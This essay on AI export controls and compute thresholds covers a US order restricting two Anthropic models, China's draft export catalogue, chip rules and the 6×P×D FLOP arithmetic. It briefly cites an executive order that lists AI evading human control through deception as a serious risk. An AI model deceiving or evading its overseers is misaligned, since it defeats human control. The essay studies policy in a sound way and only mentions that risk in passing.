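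The essay answers with a comparison from software. Programmers write source code, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. Engineers can, with difficulty, recover source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. So the chance that a user might extract the technology has not been enough in the past to trigger the deemed export rule. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because distilling a model may be far more practical than reverse engineering a program. But distillation also takes a great many queries, so the argument about extraction would support limits on bulk use by suspected laboratories much better than a ban on the student's single question.

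Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested getting around this problem by treating individual answers as the export. If an answer contains information necessary to develop some other controlled item, Anthropic has clearly released that information to the user. This seems the more promising theory for a truly dangerous answer, but it doesn't provide a legal basis for the June order, which named the two models without identifying any controlled item they would help develop.

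Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in the federal court in Washington, asking it to vacate the order and block its enforcement. The company argues that the department exceeded its authority and that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions, though that protection comes from a different statute. The reversal may have weakened Legion's case, since courts generally avoid ruling on orders that no longer bind anyone. If the suit fails for that reason, the claim that BIS can license access to a hosted model will remain untested.

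### China's draft draws the line elsewhere

On October 16, 2026, China took nearly the opposite view of hosted access in Announcement No. 48. The Ministry of Commerce (2026), together with the science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The draft was open for comment until November 15, but one part took effect at once. Until the ministry puts a final catalogue into force, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

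The draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests, according to Rong Zhihui (2026), in *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

None of these tests concerns the military. Separate entries ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core" state data and require a licence to export those trained on "important" data.

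Military purpose matters in the draft's rules on agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent technology needs a licence if, for example, it can break a job into at least 20 steps and meets set rates of accuracy and success. The draft bans its export if it reaches the high-performance standard and is "specially or mainly" for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, explains that how strictly the state controls a technology depends on where it is used and for whom.

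The EU's AI Act applies civilian rules to a mostly military product if it has even one civilian purpose. The Chinese draft instead classifies an agent by its main purpose, so one built mainly for defence counts as military even if it has civilian customers. A general-purpose agent that an army uses would presumably still count as civilian. Both the EU's exclusion and the Chinese ban are easier to apply to a specialised product than to the model inside it.

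China's export controls do not cover selling access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. A ministry spokesperson told Xie Xiyao and Huang Taoming (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Technology Catalogue*, that the core question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad therefore counts as an export, although a company that puts it on its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. On this view, answering the student's prompt is not an export, which is roughly what BIS had told American companies for years.

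The Chinese line is easier to administer because an official can determine where the weights are. But it does little to prevent misuse through hosted access, since a foreign army could still rent a model whose weights it cannot buy. Beijing may want tighter controls. In July, Reuters reported that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

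Security is only part of the motive. The ministry cites AI that writes malicious code, and the draft would ban exports of that technology. But Rong traces the policy largely to Manus, a start-up that developed an agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the sale. Beijing seems to be trying to keep valuable commercial technology at home. The catalogue's legal basis also suggests a commercial motive. It is part of China's rules on technology trade, and the ministry's *Announcement on Adjusting the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) places dual-use technologies under a separate export-control regime. Beijing can therefore restrict a civilian model without claiming that it is a military one.

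### Chips, headquarters and open weights

The American rule of November 2026 covers remote use differently, by controlling the chips. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

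The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. BIS adds together data centres that share work as a single system, and the control also applies if a later owner of the chips starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence.

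BIS calls this an end-use control, but it is a rule about whom America trusts and does very little to separate civilian from military use. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users. But a Chinese drug company that rents enough chips in Malaysia to search for new medicines would trigger the control. A company based in a country outside the group would not trigger it, even if it were training a targeting system, although other controls might apply. BIS has good practical reasons for basing the rule on a company's headquarters, which is a matter of record, whereas nobody can see from outside what a rented chip is computing. China's government could also pressure the drug company to share its computing power.

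*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The most likely ones are the chips needed for training and the moment before publication. The June order showed how little a government can do outside those chokepoints. Lawfare reports that a day after Fable and Mythos became unavailable, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download it and run it on its own machines. Z.ai advertised the model as borderless. It may not have matched Mythos, but the US government could not shut it off with an order.

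Both governments largely accept this limit. The Diffusion Rule excluded open-weight models, and the Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public. Rong names three models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. Under the draft, the open versions of the first two escape any real restriction, but ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu keeps closed, does not. Yet open models are the easiest for a foreign army to adapt, as the People's Liberation Army did with Llama. China does keep some control over the moment of release, because publishing a listed technology still requires a licence, though the licence is automatic. By late October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian.

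Some export controls can still be useful when model weights are open. According to an essay in Just Security, controls may delay rivals and make it harder for them to reach the frontier, but are unlikely to decide who leads in AI. A delay can matter a good deal if the danger is a new hacking ability and defenders need a few months to repair their software.

### What a safety law would add

In June, the government used export controls to regulate civilian AI. It found a risk in a commercial product, which left the market and began to return after its maker made commitments about future releases. A safety regulator might have done the same. The legal power came from the military-intelligence provision, but the government did not have to show that any foreign army had used the models, and American civilians lost access along with everyone else.

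The threat of restrictions remained after the order ended. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part. That threat makes the scheme start to look like licensing. On June 26, at the government's request, another developer released its new models to a small group of partners first.

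Kessler defended the process as well as the result. He said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and that BIS did not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. The lack of formal sign-off is awkward for an order about military intelligence. But passing a law can be too slow in an emergency, while a private letter takes effect the same day. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

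Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked for much the same on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick twelve questions, including what tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same capability, including open ones still in public use, and whether anyone had measured all of them against one standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back, and who would decide. A decent safety law would settle most of these questions before a company released anything. The EU's AI Act has gaps, but it specifies in advance which models face extra duties and what those duties are.

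Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS identifies the technical features that concern it, it could publish them in a temporary category of its control list, so that every developer would face the same test. This would address the secrecy and the unequal treatment, but it would not make the models any safer domestically, because export law does not prohibit an American from using one to hack an American hospital.

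## Can a computing threshold show which models matter militarily?

For a published technical test, lawmakers have mostly chosen to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while American state laws and China's draft export catalogue use 10^26. Supporters argue that a compute threshold identifies the most capable models early, but it doesn't show who will use a model or for what purpose.

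### Why regulators count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using training compute as the measure. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. A cloud provider can later confirm the figure without seeing the model's data or design. A developer might tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but cutting its compute generally makes the whole model worse. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

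Training compute is less directly linked to danger. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships in which more training compute reduces a model's prediction errors. Models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The arithmetic is easy for a standard language model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

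C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and P should then count only that fraction. China's draft test of 2 trillion parameters could therefore cover a model with fairly modest training compute.

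A developer can instead estimate the computation used by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. If the share is 50 percent, as in the Commission's examples, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about three months to reach 10^26 FLOP. The new American data-centre rule begins at about 760 of these chips, which would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold.

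### The lines and their current status

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and suit a wide range of applications. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks posing "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

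"Dual-use" here meant "dangerous", not what it means in export control. A model that could help a terrorist make a nerve agent qualified even if no army wanted it, while one that only managed an army's supplies did not. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, notes in *Double-edged tech* that American rules on pathogen research also use the term broadly, and that the EU's AI Act does not apply it to AI models.

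The order used compute as a stopgap until the Commerce Department wrote better technical conditions. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Diffusion Rule, which also used 10^26, is also gone.

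Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is still presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross that threshold, even if training is not finished. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the Act originally classified AI systems by context, and lawmakers added the compute thresholds for models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. That helps explain why the Act classifies systems by purpose and models by training compute.

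The European Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes it necessary. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). In April 2026, when tens of models were about to exceed it, the Commission had still not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

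In the United States, the 10^26 threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The largest of these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that California was still working out how to implement the law in November 2026. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and is due to take effect in January 2027. SB 53 deals with government use in a separate clause, which excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, including the Pentagon, from the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

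Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) called for a single national approach, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

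### What the numbers pick out

A general-purpose model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, is roughly the size of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family.

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is well above the EU's computing threshold and about a third of the way to California's. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk even if only schools used it, and an army could run it in every headquarters without bringing it under California's law.

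Now suppose a contractor fine-tunes the model on one billion tokens of military text, the equivalent of several thousand books.

6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

This adds one part in 15,000 to the original training compute. At 50 percent of peak speed, 256 H100s would finish in under six hours, and renting them would cost about $2,400 at the price Heim and Koessler assume. This additional training might turn an office assistant into an intelligence analyst's tool while barely changing the model's FLOP count.

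The EU's threshold for companies that modify a model, one-third of the compute used to train the original, is far too high to cover the contractor's modification. A third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the contractor would need 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as many as it has. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it can use a third of 10^25 FLOP, which is still about 1,400 times the compute it used. The European Commission wants the test to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a change from civilian to military purpose does not count by itself. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold.

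A small image-recognition model for a drone falls even further below any computing threshold. Suppose it needs 50 billion operations to process an image and three times as many to learn from one, and its developer trains it on a million images, a hundred times each. Training would take about 1.5 × 10^19 operations.

10^8 × (1.5 × 10^11) = 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP

These inputs are only illustrative, but a real model could need a thousand times as much computing and still fall below the 10^23 threshold for biological models. At the same 50 percent of peak speed, one H100 could train the illustrative model in under nine hours. Any threshold low enough to cover it would also cover models for student projects and wildlife cameras. A special threshold for aerial images, like the American one for biological data, would have the same problem, because farmers and insurers also use aerial images.

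The AI Act's model rules presumably wouldn't cover even a large model that only recognises tanks, because they apply to general-purpose models. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, can generate language or turn text into images or video, and can do a wide range of tasks. Its guidelines exclude a model that only plays chess or predicts the weather, even at 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

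A threshold therefore sorts models by scale, which is a poor guide to how they are used. It can cover a civilian model that no army uses while leaving out one that is part of a weapon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours regulating through compute, lists specialised low-compute models with dangerous capabilities among the approach's limits. Such models are hardly marginal in war. None of the three Israeli targeting systems that Khlaaf and colleagues discussed was a foundation model.

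### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler could fairly reply that nobody should expect a threshold to show which models matter militarily. They want it to serve only as an initial filter, an inexpensive measurement that selects a few models for closer testing. The test results, not the FLOP count, would then determine most of what the developer has to do. They compare the threshold to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a count of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks. They also think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, because so much harm comes from how people use a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

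The EU mostly follows this advice. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to avoid the extra duties by showing that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The model's safeguards are not enough to show this, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk.

This is a good defence of thresholds in safety law, and it partly applies to military questions too. Armies that buy commercial models often want very capable ones, as the Pentagon did with Claude. An official trying to work out which models a rival army would most want could reasonably start with a list of the largest. But the list would include many models that no army had adopted, and it would omit the drone model, which would then never reach the closer testing.

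### An ageing measure

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that her critique lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed existing laws. They agreed that better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold, but expected this to happen gradually.

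Later work has mostly supported Hooker on fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes several ways, besides steadily improving algorithms, to gain capability without crossing a threshold. One is fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. Heim and Koessler had already cited estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

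Distillation can also keep a capable model below a computing threshold. Under the EU's guidelines, developers should count the operations used to generate private training data, but not those used to train the parent model. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token, and training the smaller model takes another 9 × 10^23. The total is about half the EU's threshold because the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the parent is not counted. The smaller model will probably be less capable than its parent, but easier to run on a vehicle or in a field headquarters.

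A user can also use more compute at run time, for example by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best, and training thresholds do not count this. An army with a large data centre could get more out of a model below the threshold than a small business could from the same model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes ways to close such gaps and still supports thresholds, because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

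Updating the threshold is difficult. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because more and smaller companies will exceed it. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the 400-billion-parameter model would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, but it would be just as useful to an army.

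### Testing for capabilities instead

The American executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets no computing threshold. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a military official now decides which civilian models deserve early attention. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

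A test like this comes closer to measuring military importance than a FLOP count does. Armies and intelligence services want models that can break into networks, and a test could detect that skill in a distilled model even if its training used little compute. But the order covers only cyber skills, so a model that excels at finding targets in drone footage could score zero. A high score also would not show that a model was a military one, because a hospital's security team wants a model that finds software flaws too.

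Capability tests also have practical drawbacks. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, warns that developers may be less certain which models the order covers, because the benchmarks are classified. A compute threshold avoids this problem because anyone can calculate 6 × P × D. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues that governments should be able to pause AI development, supports compute thresholds over capability tests because no set of evaluations can cover every risk. It proposes that an expert panel revise the thresholds regularly. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

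American lawmakers are nevertheless moving towards testing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three federal bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model's release. The paper also reports that California's proposals of November 2026 include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. A monitor inside a laboratory might see which customers the laboratory serves, but not what an army does with a model on its own classified network.
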